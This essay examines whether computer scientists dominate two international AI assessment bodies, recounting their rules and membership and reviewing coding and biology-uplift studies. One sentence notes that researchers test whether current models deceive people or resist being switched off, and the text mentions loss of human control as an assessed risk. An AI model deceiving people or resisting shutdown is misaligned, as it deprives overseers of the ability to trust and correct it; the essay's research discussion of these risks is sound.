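# The balance of disciplines on AI assessment panels

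## The two panels and the complaint about who sits on them

Two international bodies now summarise the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which reviews research on the most capable AI systems. The United Kingdom commissioned the report in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Members of both bodies read other researchers' published work, judge how solid it is, and report to ministers and officials. Neither body makes regulations or recommends policies.

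Few governments could do that reading alone. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It therefore matters who does the reading. Critics complain that computer scientists outnumber economists, social scientists, lawyers, security experts and specialists in fields such as medicine or education, and that this imbalance skews what governments hear about AI's dangers. Testing the complaint requires knowing how each body works and, above all, who chooses its members.

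### The Safety Report

The Safety Report began with the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there wanted a shared body of evidence on advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing), to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

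The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The 2026 edition has a narrower focus than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems and effects on the labour market. The report connects this focus to the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that governments issued after the summit. The declaration stressed safety risks at the frontier but also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. For those broader concerns, the report points to other assessments, including the UN Panel's.

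The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the working rules, which date from February 2024, when the project still had an earlier title. Strictly, the organisational rules cover only the first report, and their drafters expected them to be revised before any later one. They give most of the power to the chair, Bengio, who makes the final decision on a report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. He appoints the writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" and picks a group of senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on the mix of writers but cannot overrule him.

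The rules on disciplines are loose. The process should include experts "across a breadth of views" and, "where relevant", seek "a diversity of backgrounds", but the rules name no field and reserve no seats. The rules on evidence are a little firmer. Reports should consider "relevant scientific, technical, and socio-economic evidence". This covers what the writers read, so a team of only computer scientists could comply by reading economics papers.

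The writing team for the 2026 edition had 33 members besides the chair: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider writing group of 24. Another 24 people served as senior advisers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the secretariat with staff of Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded.

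Governments choose the members of only one part of this structure, the Expert Advisory Panel. The 2024 rules gave one seat to each nation present at Bletchley and one to the United Nations. The UK government's July 2025 notice on *International AI Safety Report* panel members also lists nominees from the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The rules do not specify what kind of expert a government should send, and governments have interpreted the role differently. On the July 2025 list, Brazil's nominee is a professor at an institute of mathematics and computer science, Canada's is its chief science adviser, Italy's is a legal expert in the prime minister's office, Japan's is the chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Türkiye's is its industry ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations. The United States had a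 government lawyer on that list but is not among the countries named in the February 2026 edition.

These nominees advise on the report but do not write it. External specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, who for the 2026 edition included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". If the nominees cannot agree, the 2024 rules let the chair decide, and members who still object may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The disciplines of the chair and the writing team therefore probably shape the Safety Report more than those of the government nominees, even though the nominees are the most visibly international part of the project.

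### The UN Panel

The proposal for a standing UN scientific panel came from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Member states adopted the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly established the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

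In its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year on "the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", based on existing research and "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may add thematic briefs on single issues, and it updates the Assembly up to twice a year. Its task is wider than the Safety Report's because it covers benefits as well as risks, but narrower in that the Assembly confined it to the non-military domain. This excludes the area where defence and arms-control experts would have had the most obvious claim to a seat.

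The Assembly calls the Panel "multidisciplinary" in paragraph 1 and asks for "balanced geographic representation". Paragraph 1(a) lists "multidisciplinarity" among the principles for the Panel's assessments, alongside independence, scientific credibility and rigour, and inclusive participation. In paragraph 3, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people who have "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields" and bring "an interdisciplinary perspective". The list should be balanced by region and between men and women. He must consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The list may include "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation" and nobody who works for the UN system.

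The Assembly thus limited how many members could share a nationality or employer, but left the balance of disciplines to judgement. It set no minimum for economics or law and no maximum for computer science. It also did not define "multidisciplinary" or "interdisciplinary", which can differ in meaning. "Multidisciplinary" describes the Panel as a whole, and most readers would take it to mean that members come from several fields. "An interdisciplinary perspective" is one of the grounds for choosing individual members, and a computer scientist who works closely with doctors or lawyers could plausibly offer one on their own. A panel of forty such computer scientists might therefore meet the criterion in paragraph 3 but fit poorly with the description in paragraph 1.

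The limit on affiliation is also weaker than it may seem, because it applies to single organisations and not to whole sectors. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, found that four of the 40 members hold their main position at big American technology firms. The resolution allows this as long as no firm employs more than two of them.

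Guterres then had to turn the criteria into a call for applicants. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, sorts the expertise it seeks under three headings:

- artificial intelligence itself, from machine learning methods and robotics to safety and human–AI interaction;
- applied AI, in areas such as health, climate, agriculture, transport and online harms;
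- related fields, such as impact assessment, data, ethics and rights, public policy and international law.

Economists and sociologists could apply, most naturally under the last heading, which includes AI's effects on society and the economy. The social sciences also appear under applied AI, as a field in which to use the technology. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* lists machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, child development and human rights among their fields, but gives no numbers for each.

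Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on the whole list eight days later. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate, and the Ukrainian delegate had reservations about the Russian member's institutional ties. Of the speeches in the UN's summary, only Mexico's mentioned disciplines. Its delegate welcomed a "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives.

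The members serve until February 2029, in a personal capacity and without pay. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. On 1 July, they released their first report (the Preliminary Report), in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The next annual report is due for the second such conference, in New York in May 2027.

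The UN Panel divides the work differently from the Safety Report. Its appointed members write the reports, and no government nominates advisers to comment on their drafts. The Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. A UN secretariat supports it, but the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. It is less clear how the members settle disputes. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution that leaves the co-chairs and vice-chairs to devise the rules of procedure. Britain's delegate urged the members to publish those rules. The Preliminary Report contains only a brief statement that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point.

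The two bodies also share people. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another member of the UN Panel, was India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in the July 2025 list. The UN's nominee on that list, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. A similarity between the two bodies' reports is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than if separate groups had written them.

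### Discipline, employer, nationality and opinion

A person's discipline is the field in which they trained or do research. Debates about expert panels easily confuse it with other facts about the person. Rita Orji, a member of the UN Panel, shows why it helps to distinguish them. The United Nations' *Panel Members*, a page of short biographies, lists her under Nigeria, her nationality, but she works at Dalhousie University in Canada. Her discipline is computer science, though a reader judging by topic might take her for a social scientist because she works on human-centred, equitable and responsible AI. Readers can't infer her opinions from any of these facts, including how likely she thinks people are to lose control of advanced AI systems.

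A panel can look balanced on one of these measures and lopsided on another. In February 2026, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who founded a network on responsible AI, counted the UN Panel's members by nationality and by where they live and work. Counting by where members live and work instead of by nationality lowers the number from Africa from eight to three and raises the number from the United States from two to nine (Kherroubi Garcia 2026, in *Tech Futures*).

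Opinion is the easiest of the four to confuse with discipline, because critics often suppose that computer scientists share a view of AI risk. The UN Panel's critics include computer scientists such as Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in the department of computing science at Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), she and four colleagues from her laboratory object that the report gives catastrophic risk too much prominence and the harms of existing systems too little. Replacing Bengio with Dignum would change the opinions on the Panel but not its number of computer scientists.

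The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous. Bilal Mateen, who sits on the UN Panel under Pakistan, trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH. Leslie Teo was chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and now leads the development of a large language model for Southeast Asia. A researcher could correctly count Mateen under medicine and Teo under economics, or count both under AI. Any figure for a discipline's share therefore depends on a coding rule, a stated rule for assigning each person to one field. The Safety Report's contributor list gives each writer's employer, and the British notice gives each government nominee's post, but neither gives a field, so a researcher has to look up each person's training and publications.

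The category "computer scientist" also needs dividing. Someone has a computing background if they trained or mainly work in any part of computer science. Machine learning researchers are a smaller group within this category who study systems that learn from data, the method behind current general-purpose AI. Schölkopf belongs to that group. Alvitta Ottley, also on the UN Panel, has a computing background but specialises in human–computer interaction and data visualisation. Juho Kim studies how people interact with AI, and Piotr Sankowski works on algorithms as well as AI.

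Counting everyone with a computing background produces a larger share than counting only machine learning researchers, and a critic or a defender can pick whichever count suits them. Some objections also fit only the smaller group. The worry that people judge a technology too favourably, or too fearfully, because they spent their careers building it applies to someone who designs learning algorithms, but much less clearly to someone who studies how users read charts.

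### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint about the panels combines claims that need different kinds of proof. The simplest is that people with a computing background dominate the panels. Kherroubi Garcia sees "a clear bias towards computer science and engineering" on the UN Panel, in an article that otherwise welcomes its diversity. Guterres called the same 40 people "a multidisciplinary group of leading AI experts" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a group can include many disciplines and still draw most of its members from one.

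A count by discipline can largely settle the composition claim if it uses a published coding rule and separates writers, advisers and reviewers. The word "dominate" also needs a benchmark, because a majority of computer scientists might be excessive on a body that assesses effects on employment but unremarkable on one that assesses what the newest models can do. Knowing the mix of fields among the 2,600 applicants would also help show whether a lopsided panel reflects the selectors' choices or the pool of applicants.

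A second claim is that the mix of disciplines changes what the panels conclude, particularly how much weight they give each risk. Tucker and colleagues come close to this claim when they argue that the Preliminary Report's emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". However, they are discussing agendas rather than academic fields, and they do not assert that the agendas caused the emphases. They write that without an account of how the Panel chose and ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether a risk is prominent because the members judged it important or because of who the members are.

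Evidence for influence has to begin with how much space the reports give a risk, where they place it, whether they include it in the summary and how strongly they word it. A match between the members' fields and the risks they stress would fit the claim but would not prove it, because several other things could produce the same match. The Safety Report's focus on frontier AI came partly from what governments declared at Bletchley. A chair with the final say could steer a report whatever the mix of people on the panel. Some risks also have more published research behind them, and a faithful summary would reflect that. Surveys that put the same questions to experts from different fields would be more direct evidence, since they can show whether disciplines disagree about AI risk. If economists and machine learning researchers gave much the same answers, replacing one with the other would change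 little. Records of who drafted each passage and what changed because of reviewers would be better evidence than surveys.

The last claim is that the assessments are worse than they would be with a different mix of disciplines. This does not follow from the other two claims, because a panel of computer scientists might write something that economists and lawyers would have written differently but no better. A weak report also does not prove that its panel had the wrong mix. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Preliminary Report plays down disagreement, relies on evidence from AI developers and their circle, and gives too little credit to laws already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act. A lawyer on the drafting team might have corrected the treatment of existing law, but it is not clear that more lawyers would have fixed the reliance on developers' evidence. For that problem, the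 critics themselves propose published methods and declarations of interest.

Judging quality requires a standard that does not come from either side's favourite discipline. Such a standard would count the errors that specialists find in chapters outside the authors' fields and the important research that the authors missed. Forecasts are a stricter test because they can eventually be checked against events, although many of the risks at issue are rare or lie years ahead. The international panels on climate and biodiversity have worked for much longer and have faced similar complaints about which disciplines they recruit, so their record offers some evidence on what happens when the mix changes.

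## Why an expert's discipline might change a risk assessment

The influence claim is that the mix of disciplines changes what the panels conclude. For this to be true, something must lead an economist and a computer scientist who read the same papers to judge a risk differently. The most plausible reason is that a risk estimate has several parts, and no discipline has methods for all of them. Experts can work out the parts they know, but for the rest they have to trust someone else or make an assumption.

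### The steps of a risk estimate

To assess the risk that someone uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, an assessor has to judge what the system can do, who would use it for this purpose, what obstacles they would face, how much harm the weapon would do and to whom, and how institutions would respond. Several fields have methods for each of these judgments.

| Step | Question | Fields with relevant methods | What they do |
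|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the AI system do? | Machine learning, with biologists to write and mark the questions | Test models on questions and tasks |
| Use | Who would use it to build a weapon? | Security studies, criminology, psychology | Study past attackers and failed plots |
| Obstacles | What would stop them? | Microbiology, engineering, economics | Run laboratory trials; study skills, costs and supplies |
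| Harm | Whom would the weapon hurt, and how badly? | Epidemiology, medicine, sociology | Model outbreaks; find out which groups are most exposed |
| Response | What would institutions do? | Law, political science, public administration, history | Analyse the rules and how agencies behaved in earlier crises |

The same steps apply to other risks, although the details differ. For job losses, the users are employers, and the main obstacle may be the cost of reorganising a firm.

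For a single type of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly N × p × h, where N is the number of people who try, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The risk that AI adds is the value of N × p × h with AI minus its value without AI. A model's capability and the practical obstacles to an attack mostly affect p, while institutions can lower all three numbers.

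Because the terms multiply, a tenfold error in N distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in p. Suppose a panel knows p to within a factor of 2 but N only to within a factor of 50. A criminologist who narrowed the range for N to a factor of 10 would improve the estimate more than a machine learning researcher who worked out p exactly. On a panel without a criminologist, members might still spend most of their time on p, because they know how to study it.

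The steps also affect one another. More people may try if a model is more capable, and a government may tighten the rules on ordering DNA in response to a worrying test result. A panel therefore can't give each step to a different specialist and multiply their estimates.

Even the capability step needs more than one field. In September 2024, academics and civil society groups met the leaders of the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), participants wanted anthropologists and linguists to help test models in languages that AI developers neglect. If testers miss nuances in these languages, they may also miss ways for users to get round a model's safeguards.

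### Coding: much more code, slightly more software

Software shows how much the capability and obstacle steps can differ. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts that length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. A later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the rise is still more than fourfold.

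Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that programmers were not publishing several times as much software, although those figures alone might suggest it. The three economists studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The time gap made it less likely that developers in the comparison group were using AI undetected.

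After developers had adopted every type of tool in the study, their commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and their releases (finished versions that people can install) rose by only 30%. Comparing commits with releases slightly exaggerates the gap, because only the commit figure includes work by autonomous agents, which complete tasks without supervision but can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

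One explanation for the gap is a "weak link" model of production, in which people at each stage have to check and combine the work from the stage before. AI has sped up writing code more than it has sped up this checking. The elasticity of substitution, estimated at 0.25, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Any value below 1 means that more code can't make up for a shortage of reviewers.

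The model also implies that, if human effort at the next stage stayed the same, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply that stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3). Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum increase in output would be about 26%.

Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had yet to find them.

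An assessor would go wrong by using only METR's measurements or only the economists' estimates to judge how fast AI will change employment or how much it will speed up AI research. METR tracks how models' ability changes over time, while the economists estimate what happened to people who adopted particular tools. The economists' data cover only public code, and their release figures leave out the many developers who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption.

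The economists' results also depend on which models people were using. Among early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The economists conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the increase. An economist who assumed that the 2025 average would hold in 2026 could underestimate the effect.

METR has had trouble measuring the effect on people's work too. In a randomised trial in 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably led METR to underestimate the benefit. METR called the result unreliable but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than before.

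### Biology: high test scores and a failed laboratory test

Biology shows a similar gap, with more at stake. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote a test of 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. The novices scored much lower than the latest models, which suggests that people can't get all of a model's knowledge out of it, so the models' scores alone might exaggerate how much expert help a chatbot gives its users. However, the novices may have used older models than the ones that scored highest.

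In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

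Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they generally got further through the individual steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The paper suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text.

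The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the tasks in a later analysis gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. A statistician would notice this uncertainty, but a reader in a hurry might remember only that AI made no significant difference.

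The trial also covers only part of what an attack would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They did not study who would want to build a weapon or how far a pathogen would spread.

Specialist knowledge did not guarantee good forecasts. Before the results came in, subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. They expected AI to help a lot and underestimated how hard the work would be for both groups.

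The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later work suggests that their mistakes explain part of the result. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of the 77 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so the manual work may have been less of a barrier than it first seemed. The researchers say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the chat records, and that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

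Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has a larger effect on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its assessment also concerns well-resourced groups, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a trial of novices.

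### The case for a wider mix, and the replies

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is "inadequate to address critical questions". They call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. They assume that a model's danger depends on its setting. A participant in the meeting with the US AI Safety Institute made a similar point, saying that safety "is not a model property".

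Two examples support this premise. The same AI tools had a large effect on writing code but a small one on publishing software. Models that did well on biology tests gave novices little help in a laboratory.

However, people who study the setting can fall behind the technology. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, when newer models were already on sale. A lawyer or sociologist who knew the trial but not the newer models might treat its result as a lasting fact about AI. Machine learning researchers are more likely to know which results are out of date. This is a strong reason to keep them on a panel that assesses new models, but it does not show that they could have predicted the trial's result.

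Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh argue that technical experts have made mistakes about human bodies that people from other fields could have prevented. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written shortly before the Bletchley summit, they give two examples from the history of engineering. Car engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at higher rates as a result. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure that the devices worked on darker skin, so during the COVID pandemic the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels in some patients.

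These examples show that narrow expertise can cause harm, but not how often it does. Vallor and Luger picked two failures and did not compare narrow teams with mixed ones, which also make mistakes. Both examples concern product design, whereas the panels summarise research.

Cars and oximeters had been in use for years, so researchers could compare what happened to men and women, or to patients with lighter and darker skin. Some of the risks the panels assess have no such record. No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, and no chatbot is known to have helped cause a pandemic. Social scientists therefore have no past cases to study. Machine learning researchers have none either, but they can test whether current models deceive people or resist being switched off.

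Experiments on a model can help assess its capabilities, but they can't show whether a company would delay a profitable product after a bad test, or whether governments would share a warning in time. Historians and political scientists have studied similar decisions about other dangerous technologies. Those cases may be poor guides to AI, but without these experts, a panel often has to rely on guesses by people who haven't studied that history.

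Vallor and Luger also argue that some safety questions are about values. The British government wanted its summit to address "significant harm" and to keep AI in line with "our values and intentions". Vallor and Luger ask which technical experts have the training to say which harms are significant, or whose values should count.

A philosopher can explain why people disagree about how to compare deaths with lost freedoms, but no expert, in ethics or any other discipline, has the authority to settle the matter for the public. Both panels leave policy choices to governments for much the same reason.

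A panel makes some value judgements before any government reads its work. If it measures harm in deaths, a biological attack will seem far more serious than unfair decisions about welfare payments. If it counts everyone already harmed by a system, the welfare decisions might seem more serious. Ethicists, lawyers and economists often have practice at spotting such choices and stating them openly. This is a reason to include some of them on a panel, but it does not support any particular ranking of risks. Members from different countries and backgrounds might also notice value judgements that a panel made up only of professors would miss.

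*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" technologies even though they changed the world. In slides on the same work, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: the invention of a method, the making of products, and their spread through society. He points out that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. On this view, much of what governments want to know concerns the last two stages, which economists, historians and sociologists have studied for decades.

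The best reply is that AI might remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Electricity could not review a contract or check a computer program, but AI systems may be able to. The economists' model has a ceiling on output because people still have to do some of the later work. If AI could do that work without human review, the ceiling would disappear. Economists can say what follows if human review remains necessary, but they need advice from people who study AI systems to judge how long it will remain so.

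Narayanan and Kapoor, like the UN Panel's critic Virginia Dignum, are computer scientists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast their view with the belief, held by some other computer scientists, that AI will become superintelligent. They describe the two as rival worldviews, each of which can seem almost true by definition to the people who hold it.

The strongest objection to changing the panels' membership is that computer scientists can read what other fields publish. Narayanan and Kapoor borrowed a theory of how innovations spread, and METR, best known for testing models, has run randomised trials with human participants. A panel of machine learning researchers could read the study of GitHub developers as easily as anyone else. If a wider mix is only meant to supply missing knowledge, it would be simpler to give the existing panel a good reading list.

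But finding a study is usually easier than knowing how far to trust it. A reader without training in statistics might not notice that the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling. Someone who read only the summary of the coding study would not learn that its two headline figures cover different tools. Even a careful reader of the published paper on the DNA task would have believed that 56 people had requested the right pieces. Correcting that number to 29 took people who understood the biology and had the notebooks.

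This is a good argument for involving specialists, but it does not show that they need seats on the panel. Rodriguez and colleagues worked as outside researchers, and external specialists already review drafts of the Safety Report. Reviewers can correct a figure in a chapter on biological weapons, but it is harder for them to point out that the report needs a chapter on something else, because the writers have settled the outline by then.

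### The Hong and Page theorem

Some supporters of diverse groups claim there is mathematical proof that such groups make better decisions. They usually mean a theorem, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability", that Lu Hong (not the Hong of the laboratory trial) and Scott Page published in 2004 in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The theorem concerns a problem with a fixed set of possible answers, each with a value, and one best answer. Each problem-solver starts from some answer, looks for a better one and stops when they can't improve it further. A solver's ability is the average value of the answers at which they stop. In a group, one person searches until they get stuck, another carries on from there, and the group finishes when nobody can make any more progress. Hong and Page assume that:

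- no solver reaches the best answer from every starting point;
- for every answer except the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it;
- one type of solver has higher ability than all the others.

They prove that, under these conditions, a randomly chosen group can outperform a group of the best individuals if the pool of candidates is large enough. The pool may contain many copies of the same type of solver, and the proof depends on this.

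Suppose a problem has four answers, worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ana can turn either of the two worst answers into the best one, but she can't improve on 2/3. Ben can only turn the answer worth 2/3 into the best one. If they start from each answer equally often, Ana averages 0.92 and Ben 0.58. Someone who picked a team of two by ability from a large pool would choose two people with Ana's skills, and they would get stuck whenever they started from 2/3. Ana and Ben together would always reach the best answer, although Ben is much weaker on his own.

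The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. In a very large pool, the best individuals are all copies of one solver, and the theorem assumes that this solver sometimes fails. A large enough random group will include every type of solver, and the theorem also assumes that one of them can always improve on an answer that isn't the best. Thompson also found a gap in the published theorem. Solvers could keep switching between two equally good answers without ever improving, so the proof needs an extra condition to rule this out. In her view, nothing about real groups of people follows from the mathematics.

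Her objection doesn't undermine the example of Ana and Ben, but it shows how little of the example applies to an expert panel. Forty computer scientists are not forty copies of one person, so a panel could have some of the theorem's kind of diversity within one discipline. For example, a specialist in algorithms and a specialist in how people use charts may get stuck in different places. But an economist and a computer scientist who use the same statistical methods might make the same mistakes. The theorem also does not account for the time that people from different fields need to understand one another.

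The assumption that everyone can recognise a better answer when they see it fits a panel least. The recount of the laboratory notebooks comes close to meeting it, because other biologists can check which pieces of DNA fit together. The assumption fails when a panel must weigh job losses against the loss of human control over AI, because members may disagree about which answer is better and no calculation can settle the disagreement.

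## Counting the members by discipline

Both bodies publish the names of the people who work for them, so the claim about composition is the easiest part of the complaint to check. Kherroubi Garcia published a count of the UN Panel's disciplines four days after the General Assembly appointed it. He found eight members from outside computer science and engineering: two from physics and one each from philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. By his count, the other 32 of the 40 members, or 80%, come from computer science and engineering. He did not name the eight or explain how he classified members, so testing his figure requires a new count.

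### The UN Panel

The United Nations publishes a short biography of each member. The recount below uses those biographies and puts each person in one field, under this rule:

- A member belongs to the field in which they trained or hold an academic post or, failing that, the field in which they made their career before moving into AI.
- If a member holds a post in two fields, the one listed first counts.
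- If the UN gives none of this information, the member's main work decides.

Under this rule, 31 of the 40 members (78%) belong to computing. The other nine are two physicists (Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús), a philosopher (Mark Coeckelbergh), a physician (Bilal Mateen), a journalist (Maria Ressa), an economist (Leslie Teo), an expert on children's rights online (Sonia Livingstone), an environmental scientist (Awa Bousso Dramé) and a specialist in AI governance (Andrei Neznamov).

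This list closely matches Kherroubi Garcia's. The psychologist he counted is probably Livingstone, the lawyer Neznamov and the English graduate Ressa. He lists no economist, so he presumably counted Teo among the other 32. If so, the two counts differ by one person.

Several members could reasonably count under another discipline. Teo, the economist who now builds a language model, is the hardest case. Counting him under computing would raise that total to 32 and leave the Panel with no economist. Jian Wang counts under computing because he founded Alibaba Cloud and designed its systems, but the UN names only the university he attended, not his subject. A degree in another field would move him out of computing under the same rule.

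Neznamov works on governance and "human-centric" AI at an AI research institute and at the Russian bank Sberbank, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. A reader who saw only his employers might mistake him for a computer scientist. Aleksandra Korolova, an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton, counts under computing because computer science comes first in her title. However, her research on AI's effects on society covers much of what critics want from social scientists. Martha Palmer also works in two disciplines, computer science and linguistics.

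Dramé's discipline is a matter of judgement. She has a doctorate from University College London and runs a company called CoastGIS. GIS usually stands for geographic information systems, the software behind digital maps. That suggests environmental science, but the UN calls her a "Scientist in AI".

A strict count, leaving out Wang, Korolova and Palmer, would be 28. A loose count, including anyone who trained or now mainly works in computing, would add Teo, Dramé, Mateen (the chief AI officer of a health organisation) and Orús (who co-founded a company that combines AI with quantum computing), for a total of 35. Computing's share is therefore between 70% and 88%. For it to be only half, 11 of the 31 would have to belong elsewhere, and the biographies contain far fewer doubtful cases than that.

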